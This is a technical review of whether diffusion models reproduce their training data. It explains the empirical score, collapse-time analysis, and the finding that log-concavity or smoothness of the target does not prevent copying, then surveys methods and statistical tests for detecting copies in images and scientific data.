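# Copying of training data by score-based generative models, and whether log-concavity or smoothness can prevent it

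## Scores, noise and the two conditions in question

Score-based generative models, also known as diffusion models, are machine-learning systems that turn random noise into images, sounds or simulated physical data. A developer starts with $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers such as the pixel values of an image. The examples come from an unknown distribution, called the target distribution. A neural network learns to remove noise from the examples, and a sampling program then uses it to turn fresh noise into new data in small steps. The method works very well for images, audio and video, and physicists and cosmologists use it in place of simulators that require much more computation.

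Sometimes the output is a near-duplicate of a training example. Guth, Lempereur and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Strongly Log-Concave Generative Models*, considered this unacceptable for scientific work and proposed models with a property called conditional strong log-concavity. Roughly, the distribution factorises from coarse to fine, and the distribution of each layer of detail, given the coarser part, has a single rounded peak. They wrote that this property "guarantees diverse generations without memorization issues". It is not obvious that it does, or that log-concavity would be responsible rather than smoothness alone. Diffusion models learn the slope of a log-density, and both conditions concern its curvature.

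### Adding noise and removing it

The noising half of the method involves no learning. At time $t$ it shrinks a data point $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise:

$$x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\;z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d).$$

At $t=1$ the point has shrunk to 37% of its original size and the noise has standard deviation 0.93. By $t=5$ it has shrunk to less than 1%. The distribution $p_t$ of the noised points approaches a standard Gaussian exponentially fast whatever the data looked like, as Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*.

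The score at each noise level is the gradient of the log-density, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$. At every point $x$, it points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. If the target is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then $p_t$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v_t = e^{-2t}s^2 + 1 - e^{-2t}$, and the score is $-x/v_t$, which points toward the mean and grows in magnitude with distance from it.

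Scores matter because they are all one needs to run the noising backwards. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) built its framework on this fact: the reverse process depends on the data only through the score of the noised data. Generation starts from pure Gaussian noise at a large time $T$ and works back to zero. For a small backward step of length $h$, the sampler replaces the current point $x$ by

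$$x + h\,\bigl(x + 2\nabla\log p_t(x)\bigr) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. There is also a deterministic version, which drops the fresh noise and the factor 2. With the exact score and the right starting distribution, both versions have the same distribution at every noise level, as *Posterior Flow Matching* (2026) points out. So in the ideal case the choice of sampler makes no difference to the distribution of the output, and the score settles everything.

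Nobody has the exact score, since nobody has the target distribution. Denoising score matching gets around this by regression. The developer takes a training example, adds noise $z$ that the computer has just drawn and therefore knows, and trains a network $f_t$ to output $-z$ from the noisy point alone. With $\sigma_t = \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}$, the loss at noise level $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{dn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_z\,\bigl\|f_t(e^{-t}x_{0,i}+\sigma_t z)+z\bigr\|^2 .$$

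A network trained to predict noise also learns the score. Many combinations of data point and noise lead to the same noisy point $x_t$, so the network cannot recover $z$ exactly. Under squared error, its best output is the average of $-z$ over those combinations. By Tweedie's formula, that average equals $\sigma_t\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$, so dividing the output by $\sigma_t$ gives the score. *Score Shocks* (2026) writes the objective in an equivalent form, as the squared gap between the network and the score of the added noise, with a weight for each noise level.

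This argument requires averaging the loss over the whole target distribution, but a developer can average it only over $n$ training examples. The exact minimiser of that average is the score of the noised training set, called the empirical score, and it leads the reverse process back to the training examples.

### Copying, novelty and fidelity

A model memorises, or copies, when it generates samples that nearly coincide with individual training examples. "Generalization" is a poor name for the opposite because it conflates two properties, which Marion and Wu (2026) separate in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. Novelty means that the samples are not copies of training data, and fidelity means that their distribution is close to the target distribution.

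Neither novelty nor image quality guarantees the other. A generator that outputs pure Gaussian noise never copies anything, but it never produces a recognisable picture either. One that returns a randomly chosen training image produces flawless pictures, none of them new.

Marion and Wu credit the second generator with high fidelity, and it would also score well on common image metrics. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they tracked two such metrics, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the sliced Wasserstein distance. Both had almost the same values against training images as against held-out images, even as the network went from generating new pictures to copying training images. A good value on either metric is therefore not evidence against copying.

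A very low training loss does not prove copying either. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analyse a simplified network whose loss can fall almost to zero while its samples follow a plain Gaussian that resembles neither the training set nor the target distribution.

Copying defeats the purpose of using a generative model as a surrogate simulator. A scientist runs the slow simulator a limited number of times, trains the model on the results, and uses it to generate most of the data quickly. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) calls the hoped-for gain amplification and measures it by a factor $G = n_{\text{equiv}}/n$, where $n$ is the number of simulator runs used for training and $n_{\text{equiv}}$ is the number that would describe the target as accurately as an unlimited supply of generated samples. If $G$ is 1 or less, the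 generated samples describe the target no better than the training data do.

For a pure copier, $G$ is exactly 1, because a histogram of its output converges to the histogram of the training set. If a physicist trains such a model on 1,000 events, generates a million and treats them as independent, the quoted statistical error will be about 32 times too small.

Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025) state in *Forecasting Generative Amplification* that a model cannot do better than its training data without assumptions beyond that data. In one example with a very strong assumption, the target is a Gaussian of known width, and the model is a Gaussian whose mean they fit to 1,000 points. The fit estimates the probability of the interval from 0 to 0.5 as accurately as a sample about 70 times the size of its training data. A neural network without the Gaussian formula built in gained far less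 on data spread around a ring, with a factor of about 7 in two dimensions. In four dimensions, the estimated factor was 2.8, but the true one was about 1.3.

According to Diefenbacher and colleagues, a network has something close to a smoothness constraint in place of a formula. In particle physics, there are sometimes independent grounds for assuming smoothness. *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo* (2026) observes that the collision probabilities it models have no structure finer than certain mass peaks, whose widths physicists know. There is no such guarantee for measured data, and Diefenbacher and colleagues advise against amplifying them because a network cannot learn a feature too fine to show up in its training set.

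### Log-concavity and smoothness

The two conditions are easier to define if we write the density as $p(x) \propto e^{-E(x)}$, where $E$ is called the energy. Chewi (2024) explains in the draft textbook *Log-Concave Sampling* that the name comes from statistical physics, where low-energy states are the likely ones. A valley of the energy is a peak of the density, and the score is $-\nabla E$. The Hessian of $E$, the matrix of its second derivatives, gives the curvature of the energy at each point and in each direction.

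A density is log-concave if this curvature is nowhere negative. That rules out two separate peaks, since the energy would have to bulge upwards between them. Guth and colleagues call a density strongly log-concave if there are constants $0 < \alpha \le \beta$ with

$$\alpha\, I \;\preceq\; \nabla^2 E(x) \;\preceq\; \beta\, I \qquad \text{for all } x,$$

meaning that the curvature lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at every point and in every direction. The lower bound makes the energy rise at least as steeply as a parabola, so the tails are as thin as a Gaussian's. The upper bound limits sharpness: around its peak the density falls off no faster than a Gaussian of variance $1/\beta$.

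Usage varies on this point. Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, require only the lower bound. Rows 1 to 3 of this table are their examples, and the third has no upper bound.

| Density | Curvature of the energy | Lower bound α > 0? | Upper bound β? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance $s^2$ | $1/s^2$ everywhere | yes, $1/s^2$ | yes, $1/s^2$ |
| Logistic, $e^{-x}/(1+e^{-x})^2$ | 1/2 at the centre, falling towards 0 in the tails | no, though log-concave | yes, 1/2 |
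| $4x\,e^{-2x^2}$ for $x>0$ | $4 + 1/x^2$ | yes, 4 | no |
| Equal mixture of Gaussians at $\pm a$, variance 1 | $1 - a^2/\cosh^2(ax)$ | only if $a<1$ | yes, 1 |

In the last row, the density has two peaks once $a$ exceeds 1. With $a=3$, the curvature midway between them is −8, so the density is far from log-concave. But the curvature never exceeds 1, no matter how far apart the peaks are.

Smoothness limits how fast the score changes by requiring that, for some constant $L$, $\|\nabla\log p(x)-\nabla\log p(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling* (Balasubramanian, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption without assuming any convexity. The condition keeps all curvature values between $-L$ and $L$. The two-peaked density with $a=3$ satisfies it with $L=8$. Only the upper bound limits how sharp a peak can be, and it is the same requirement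 as the $\beta$ in Guth and colleagues' definition. Smoothness and log-concavity therefore share one inequality under Guth and colleagues' definition, but none under Saumard and Wellner's.

The size of the constants matters as much as their existence. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01 is strongly log-concave with $\alpha=\beta=10{,}000$, even though it is a narrow spike.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

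Guarantees about generative models bound a distance between the target and the generated distribution, and how informative a bound is depends on the distance used. The total variation between $p$ and $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$, is the average log-ratio of the two densities over samples from $p$. The Fisher divergence, $\mathrm{FI}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p\|\nabla\log p-\nabla\log q\|^2$, is the mean squared gap between the two scores, which score matching is designed to reduce.

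KL is the stronger of the first two. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a small KL divergence implies a small total variation, but not the reverse. Guth and colleagues use this inequality to bound their overall error in total variation. The generator that returns random training examples has a total variation of 1, the maximum, from any target with a continuous density, because its output is always on the training list and the target gives that finite list probability zero.

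The Fisher divergence is in general the weakest of these measures. It is zero only when the distributions agree, but it can be tiny even when they differ greatly. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare an equal mixture of Gaussians at $\pm a$ with a mixture of the same two Gaussians in proportions 3/4 and 1/4. Near either peak the two log-densities differ by an almost constant amount, so their gradients, the scores, nearly agree. The scores differ noticeably only between the peaks, where almost no samples fall. The Fisher divergence is at most $4a^2e^{-a^2/2}$, which for $a=10$ is below $10^{-19}$, while the total variation is close to 1/4. *Diffusion-PINN Sampler* (2024) gives the same kind of example in any dimension, with a KL divergence that stays large.

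*Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) cites a recent theorem about mixtures whose components are individually well behaved. If a distribution has small Fisher divergence from such a mixture, it is close in KL to a mixture of the same components, possibly with different weights. A small Fisher divergence therefore keeps the shapes of the peaks accurate but may leave their proportions wrong.

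A log-Sobolev inequality removes the weakness. A distribution $q$ satisfies one with constant $\rho>0$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\rho}\,\mathrm{FI}(p\,\|\,q)\qquad\text{for every } p.$$

For distributions with well-separated peaks, $\rho$ can be exponentially small, which makes the inequality useless. Strong log-concavity guarantees $\rho\ge\alpha$ by the Bakry–Émery criterion. This is the technical reason for wanting log-concavity in a model trained on scores, because when $\alpha$ is not too small, a model whose score is close to the target's is also close to the target.

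In that use of the inequality, $p$ is the target and $q$ is the learned model, so the relevant constant is the model's. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022) stress in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* that this is an advantage in practice, because the developer knows the model but knows the target only through samples. The Fisher divergence in the inequality is an average over the target distribution, while training lowers only a substitute computed from $n$ examples. To bound the difference between the two, they need a limit on how rich the class of candidate models is, which log-concavity does not provide. When the only unknown is the mean of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian, and the mean has length at most $R$, their bound on the expected KL error is of order $R\sqrt{(R^2+d)/n}$. A network flexible enough to represent the empirical score comes with no such limit on richness.

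## Why the exact solution of the training problem copies

The exact minimiser of the training loss has an explicit formula, which anyone with the training set can evaluate without a network.

### The score of the noised training set

Suppose the noising process starts from the training set instead of the target distribution. By time $t$, each example $x_i$ has become a Gaussian cloud centred on $e^{-t}x_i$, with variance $\sigma_t^2 = 1-e^{-2t}$ in every direction. The noised training set is therefore a mixture of $n$ Gaussians:

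$$\hat p_t(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}\bigl(x;\; e^{-t}x_i,\; \sigma_t^2 I_d\bigr).$$

Each Gaussian on its own has the score $-(x-e^{-t}x_i)/\sigma_t^2$. The gradient of the logarithm of a sum is a weighted average of the gradients for the separate terms, so the empirical score is

$$\nabla\log\hat p_t(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\Bigl(e^{-t}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,x_i \;-\; x\Bigr), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\|x-e^{-t}x_i\|^2/2\sigma_t^2\bigr)}{\sum_{j}\exp\bigl(-\|x-e^{-t}x_j\|^2/2\sigma_t^2\bigr)}.$$

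The weights are positive and add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, $w_i(x)$ is the probability that the noisy point $x$ came from example $i$. The score points from $x$ towards $e^{-t}$ times the weighted average of the training examples.

The regression in denoising score matching leads to the same formula. With $n$ training examples, only $n$ combinations of example and noise could have produced $x$, and example $i$ requires the noise $z=(x-e^{-t}x_i)/\sigma_t$. Averaging $-z$ with the weights $w_i$ and dividing by $\sigma_t$ gives the empirical score. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* that the loss has the same minimiser for any positive weighting of the noise levels.

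### Two training points

The weights are easiest to follow in one dimension with two training points, −1 and +1. It helps to use a variant of the noising process that adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ without shrinking the data. Its name is variance-exploding, because the total variance grows without limit, while the version with shrinking is variance-preserving. The ratio of the weight on +1 to the weight on −1 is then

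$$\frac{w_+(x)}{w_-(x)} = \exp\left(\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{2x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

At the point $x=0.1$, slightly to the right of the middle, this gives:

| Noise σ | Ratio of weights | Weighted average of the two points | Empirical score at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.0997 | −0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 9.2 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | $e^{20}\approx 4.9\times10^{8}$ | 1.00 | 90 |

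At $\sigma=1$ the two clouds overlap so much that a point at 0.1 could have come from either example with almost equal probability. The weighted average is almost equal to the point's position, so the score is close to zero. At $\sigma=0.1$ the weight on −1 is about two billionths, and the score is a strong pull towards +1. The point is still only slightly closer to +1 than to −1, but the exponent has $\sigma^2$ in its denominator, so as the noise falls, any fixed difference in distance eventually puts nearly all the weight on the nearest example. The same is true with 50,000 training examples in thousands of dimensions.

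### Where the reverse process ends

When the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the reverse process recovers the distribution that the noising started from. Here that distribution is the training set, so the sampler copies it. The only gap in this argument is that a real sampler starts from a pure Gaussian, which differs slightly from the noised training set at time $T$.

Pidstrigach (2022) closed this gap in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, three years before Baptista and colleagues' paper. He proved that a wrong starting distribution can change how often each training example appears but cannot produce anything else. The mismatch in proportions is also no larger at the end than at the start. To test this on images, he computed the exact score for CIFAR-10, whose noised training distribution is a mixture of 50,000 Gaussians, and ran 1,000 paths with it. Their average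 distance to the nearest training image fell to zero. Paths that used a pretrained network instead stayed some distance from the training images and produced new ones.

Pidstrigach's theorem also covers scores with bounded error. When he added 1 to every coordinate of the exact CIFAR-10 score, the samples were still almost identical to training images, at a distance of about 0.07, but they were mostly white ones. Subtracting 1 gave black ones. Close to $x_i$ and at low noise, the variance-exploding score is about $-(x-x_i)/\sigma^2$, so adding a constant vector $e$ moves its zero from $x_i$ to $x_i+\sigma^2 e$. This shift disappears as $\sigma$ goes to zero, which is why the samples are still copies. A model can generate something new only if its deviation from the empirical score grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

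Baptista and colleagues treat the deterministic sampler, and they follow individual paths. In the variance-exploding case its equation of motion is

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\bigl(x-\bar x_\sigma(x)\bigr), \qquad \bar x_\sigma(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,x_i .$$

Each time $\sigma$ falls by 1%, the point moves 1% of the way towards the weighted average $\bar x_\sigma$. If the average stayed fixed at one training example, the distance to that example would shrink in proportion to $\sigma$ and reach zero. The proof has to show that the average settles at one training example.

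Baptista and colleagues use Voronoi cells. The cell of $x_i$ is the region closer to $x_i$ than to any other training example. They shrink each cell slightly, keeping only the points whose squared distance to $x_i$ is at least $\delta^2$ smaller than their squared distance to any other example. Inside the shrunken cell, every other example has a weight below $\exp(-\delta^2/2\sigma^2)$. In the two-point case, $x=0.1$ has a margin of $\delta^2=0.4$, which gives the $e^{-20}$ found above for $\sigma=0.1$.

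Once the noise is low enough, the weighted average is so close to $x_i$ that the motion on the boundary of the shrunken cell points inwards, so a path inside the cell can no longer leave. From then on the motion is nearly linear, as Baptista (2026) says in a talk on the result, *Dynamics and Memorization Behaviour of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, and the path ends at $x_i$.

The theorem requires the training examples to be distinct, which they are with probability one if the target has a density. From any starting point, the path stays within a bounded region, and every point where it can end is either a training example or lies on a boundary between cells. If it ends inside a cell, the whole path converges to that cell's training example, and its distance from the example is of order $\sigma$. Baptista and colleagues prove this for both noising processes. In the variance-preserving case,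 the centres $e^{-t}x_i$ move during generation but approach the training examples as $t$ goes to zero. The result is weaker only in its bound on the other weights, which becomes $\exp(-\delta^2/4\sigma^2)$.

The boundary case occurs, for example, with training points at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ in the plane. A path that starts on the vertical axis always has equal weights on both points, so it moves along the axis to the origin, which is not a training example. Baptista and colleagues conjecture that paths end this way with probability zero, and *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) contains a proof. For almost every starting point the deterministic path converges, and with the right starting distribution the endpoints have exactly the distribution of the training set. The exceptional starting points still have probability zero if the starting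 Gaussian is slightly different.

The same paper estimates the noise level below which its proof guarantees trapping. For CIFAR-10 and shrunken cells with $\delta=1$, this level is about 0.17 on average, which a standard sampler reaches in the last quarter of its steps. The guarantee is worst-case, so trapping can happen earlier. The level is higher for isolated images and for images that occur several times in the training set, because duplicates have a larger combined weight.

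It also shows that a model can copy even when the error in its score is unbounded. A denoiser estimates the clean example, and its error is $\sigma^2$ times the error in the score. If a learned denoiser is smooth and its error goes to zero everywhere as the noise vanishes, deterministic paths inside the shrunken cells still end at the training examples. An error in the score that grows like $1/\sigma$ is unbounded, but the corresponding denoising error is of order $\sigma$, which goes to zero, so the model still copies.

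### When a path becomes tied to one example

These theorems establish where generation ends, but not when during sampling that endpoint is determined. If copying happened only as the last bit of noise was removed, a developer could stop the sampler slightly early and get new samples with a little noise on them.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, calculated when a path becomes tied to a single training example and called this the collapse time $t_C$. Because generation runs from large $t$ down to zero, a larger $t_C$ means an earlier collapse. Before the collapse, the noised training set and the noised target have nearly the same density where paths typically are, and individual examples have no noticeable effect. After the collapse, the noised training set consists of separate clouds, and each path is inside one of them.

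For a Gaussian target with variance $s^2$ in every direction, comparing volumes gives the collapse time. The volume that a distribution typically fills is the exponential of its entropy. For a Gaussian of variance $v$ in $d$ dimensions, this volume is $(2\pi e v)^{d/2}$. At time $t$ the noised target has variance $v_t = e^{-2t}s^2+\sigma_t^2$. The noised training set consists of $n$ clouds of variance $\sigma_t^2$, which have total volume $n(2\pi e\sigma_t^2)^{d/2}$ as long as they do not overlap.

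At high noise, this total exceeds the volume of the noised target, so the clouds have to overlap and merge. As the noise falls, they shrink faster than the noised target does. They come apart when the two volumes are equal:

$$n\,\sigma_t^{d} = v_t^{d/2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n^{2/d} = \frac{v_t}{\sigma_t^2} = 1+\frac{s^2}{e^{2t}-1}.$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_C = \frac12\log\left(1+\frac{s^2}{n^{2/d}-1}\right).$$

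Biroli and colleagues state the same formula for a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, each with variance $s^2$. The formula does not depend on the distance between the Gaussians. Their derivation has the rigour usual in theoretical physics and assumes that $n$ and $d$ grow together with $\log n/d$ fixed. In simulations with 20,000 points and several values of $d$, the measured collapse agreed well with the formula.

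If $s=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $d=100$, then $n^{2/d}=10^{0.08}\approx1.202$, so $t_C\approx0.89$. At that time $\sigma_t^2\approx0.83$, so 83% of the variance is still noise. The sample would look like almost pure static, but its final form is already largely determined.

The weights lead to the same result. For this target, at a noisy version of training example 1, the other examples together typically have about $n\sigma_t^{d}$ times the weight of example 1. At $t=1$ this ratio is about 7, so example 1 has only an eighth of the total weight. At $t=0.5$ the ratio is at most about a millionth, so example 1 has almost all the weight, although noise still makes up 63% of the variance. With 100 dimensions, the change is gradual and varies from path to path. It becomes a sharp threshold only as $d$ grows.

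Physicists know this calculation from the Random Energy Model, a simple model of glasses in which a few lowest-energy states come to dominate a sum over a huge number of states. Here each training example is a state, and its energy is its squared distance from the noisy point, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same method to find when multimodal models collapse onto the best-matching training point.

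### Why more data barely delays the collapse

At the collapse, $\sigma_t^2/v_t = n^{-2/d}$, so noise makes up a share $n^{-2/d}$ of the variance. To delay the collapse until this share has fallen to $q$, one needs $n=q^{-d/2}$ training examples, a number that grows exponentially with the dimension. In 100 dimensions with $s=1$, this means:

| Noise share of the variance at collapse | Collapse time | Training examples required |
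|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.89 | $10^4$ |
| 50% | 0.35 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 10% | 0.05 | $10^{50}$ |
| 1% | 0.005 | $10^{100}$ |

Going from 10,000 examples to 100,000 lowers the share only from 83% to 79%, because volume depends so strongly on radius in high dimensions. When $d=100$, halving the noise variance divides the volume of each cloud by $2^{50}$, so filling the same space would take $2^{50}$ times as many clouds.

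With the same 10,000 examples in two dimensions, the collapse happens only once noise has fallen to 0.01% of the variance, so a sampler that stopped just before it would return new points with hardly any noise. In 100 dimensions, a sampler that stopped before the collapse would return a sample that is mostly noise. No finite number of examples brings $t_C$ to zero, so a sampler that runs to the end with the exact empirical score copies in any dimension.

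Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the required number of examples is smaller than the pixel count suggests. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) treats data on a surface of dimension $p$ inside a larger space of dimension $d$, and finds that the required number of examples still grows exponentially, but in $p$ instead of $d$. For images, $p$ can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

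To test whether the collapse occurs in trained networks, Biroli and colleagues used 2,000 ImageNet pictures of lesser pandas and seashores, and 200 LSUN pictures of churches and conference rooms. They stopped each path partway, made two copies of it, and continued both with independent noise. The copies ended at different training images if they split the path early in generation, and at the same one if they split it late. The change came close to the time that the volume argument predicts, with the entropy estimated from the data. They kept the training sets this small because the network could not represent the exact score at low noise for larger ones. With 40,000 LSUN pictures, the same architecture generated new images.

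### A log-concave target does not prevent it

The target in the worked example is a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, for which $\alpha=\beta=1$. No distribution with variance 1 in every direction can be more strongly log-concave (larger $\alpha$) or smoother (smaller $\beta$). Its true score is the simple linear function $-x$ at every noise level, but the empirical score still has a lower training loss.

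Choosing a Gaussian with a different curvature would not help either. A smaller $s$ makes the curvature $1/s^2$ larger and the collapse time smaller, but the noise share at the collapse is $n^{-2/d}$ for every $s$. Baptista and colleagues also drew the 20 points in their two-dimensional demonstration from a Gaussian. The paths they plotted first moved towards the bulk of the data, then turned and ended at individual training points.

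At low noise, the density that belongs to the empirical score is neither log-concave nor smooth. With training points at −1 and +1, the curvature of its energy midway between them is $1/\sigma^2-1/\sigma^4$, which is negative for $\sigma<1$ and reaches −9,900 at $\sigma=0.1$. At the training points themselves, the curvature approaches $1/\sigma^2$, so no fixed upper bound holds as the noise vanishes. Such an irregular score is hard for a network to learn, and *Taking a Big Step* (2025) uses this difficulty to explain why large learning rates prevent copying. Even when the target is log-concave and smooth, the exact solution can be neither, so a guarantee against copying has to come from restricting the learned model or its training.

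## Detecting copies in images and in scientific data

No trained network matches the empirical score exactly, so one has to measure whether a particular model copies. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that Google's text-to-image model Imagen sometimes reproduces training images almost exactly, even though it had reportedly not overfitted, as Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues recall in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026). Images that occurred several times in the training set were easier to extract, but repetition did not account for every case. Somepalli and colleagues reported copied training images in the same year, in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*

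### Distances, features and thresholds

The simplest detector computes the pixel-by-pixel distance from a generated sample to every training example and reports a copy if the smallest distance is below a threshold. The right threshold depends on the picture. Two photographs of a clear sky are close in pixel values even when neither is a copy. A copy shifted by a few pixels can be far from its original if the picture has a lot of fine detail.

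A ratio of distances solves the problem with the sky photograph. Under a common rule that Garnier-Brun and colleagues state, a sample is a copy if its distance to the nearest training example is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. For the sky photograph both distances are small, so the ratio is close to 1 and the rule does not count it as a copy. But the rule misses copies of any image that occurs twice in the training set, because the two nearest examples are then equally close. These repeated images are especially likely to be copied. Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *RELICT-NI*, instead divide the distance to the nearest training example by the average distance to the 50 nearest, which a single duplicate hardly changes.

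To catch shifted or recoloured copies, researchers compare features instead of pixels. They use a copy-detection network, such as the widely used SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), to turn each image into a list of numbers that changes little under cropping, flipping or recolouring. They then compute the cosine similarity between two such lists.

SSCD thresholds vary between studies. MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that make the image generator Stable Diffusion copy training images, counts any similarity above 0.5 as a copy. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in requiring 0.7 for a whole copy and 0.5 for a copied template. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) classifies samples above 0.9 as copied and samples below 0.5 as new, and leaves out those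 in between. An image with a similarity of 0.6 would therefore be a copy in the first study, a copied template in the second, and excluded from the third.

Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 generated images by hand and found that SSCD separated whole copies from new images almost perfectly, but could miss a copy that was nearly identical to its original except in one small region.

Jing and colleagues instead chose their alarm threshold by fixing the rate of false alarms in advance. They monitored a CIFAR-10 model during sampling and computed a score from the network's internal activity at each of its 18 steps. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of runs ending in new images would trigger an alarm at any step, based on several hundred such runs. The detector caught 99.6% of the runs that ended in copies. On average, the alarm came at a noise level that the sampler reaches between its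 seventh and eighth steps. This fits the finding of Biroli and colleagues that a path becomes tied to one example long before the noise is gone. The test data contained no ambiguous cases, so the detector's performance is known only for clear ones.

### Why a count of close matches is not enough

A detector with a fixed threshold counts matches, but it does not show how many to expect from a model that does not copy. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, argue that finding this baseline is the main difficulty, and that an obvious way to estimate it gives wrong answers.

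The obvious way to detect copying is a test that Meehan and colleagues published in 2020, which checks whether generated samples lie closer to the training set than held-out real examples do. Strongly negative scores are supposed to indicate copying. Majhi and Bagchi tried the test on four models, using a ten-dimensional standard Gaussian with 200 training points and 200 held-out points. Three of the models draw from a Gaussian of a given width and don't use the training set. The fourth takes a fifth of its samples from the training set and adds a little noise to them.

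| Model | Mean distance to nearest training point | Score in the 2020 test | p-value in the permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Width 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Width 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Width 1.0, a fifth copied | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The held-out points have a mean distance of 2.14. The model with width 0.7 gets a much more suspicious score than the model that actually copies, because its samples stay near the centre, where the real points are densest. These samples are unusually close to the training points, but they are just as close to the held-out points.

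The permutation test removes this error by asking whether the samples prefer the training images to other real images of the same kind. The auditor takes equal numbers of training and held-out images, and computes a statistic $S$ that measures how much more the generated samples resemble the training images. Then the auditor pools the real images, relabels a random half of them as "training", and computes the statistic again. After $B$ such relabellings with values $S_1,\dots,S_B$, the p-value is

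$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : S_b \ge S\}}{1+B}.$$

If the model has no special relation to its training images, the true labelling is no different from a random one, and $p$ is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic, any model and any number of images, provided the training and held-out images come from a random split of one pool. With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/200, or 0.005.

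A low p-value shows only that the samples depend on the particular training images. An overfitted network can produce samples slightly closer to its training images without copying any of them. The choice of statistic therefore matters. One candidate is the share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image. Another is the number of near-duplicates (samples within a small radius of a training image) minus the corresponding number for held-out images. Majhi and Bagchi set the radius to a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest neighbour.

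They compared these statistics on 29 image generators whose copies they had counted directly. Both statistics detected all four generators that copied in at least a fifth of their samples. The nearest-image share also gave a p-value below 0.05 for seven of the 24 generators that copied almost nothing, while the near-duplicate count did so for none. The near-duplicate count was also more sensitive to real copies. When they planted 10 copies among 500 new samples, it detected them in all five repetitions, while the nearest-image share needed about 50 copies.

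### Copying on CIFAR-10 as the training set grows

Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion networks with 3.9 million parameters on between 100 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained each network for 100,000 steps, unless the table states otherwise, and drew 500 samples from it. The p-values come from a refined near-duplicate statistic that combines all radii up to the chosen one.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied | p-value |
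|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1,000, second run | 6 | 6 | 0.68 |
| 1,000, three times as many steps | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

With 100 training images, the network behaves almost like the exact solution of the training problem. Copying falls steeply between 500 and 1,000 training images, and none of the samples are copies when there are 2,000 or more.

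Larger training sets in this series also meant fewer repetitions of each image. Each step used 128 images, so the network trained on each image about 128,000 times with a set of 100, 12,800 times with a set of 1,000, and only 256 times with a set of 50,000. Repetition matters even when the number of images is fixed, since the same network went from a handful of copies to 24 in the longer run at 1,000 images. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 1,000 images are enough to prevent copying, even for this network, for reasons the next section discusses.

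P-values can also mislead. In that longer run, the network made 24 copies, yet the test narrowly missed the 5% level. The p-value fell to 0.02 when Majhi and Bagchi replaced the held-out images, which came from CIFAR-10's test set, with unused images from the training collection.

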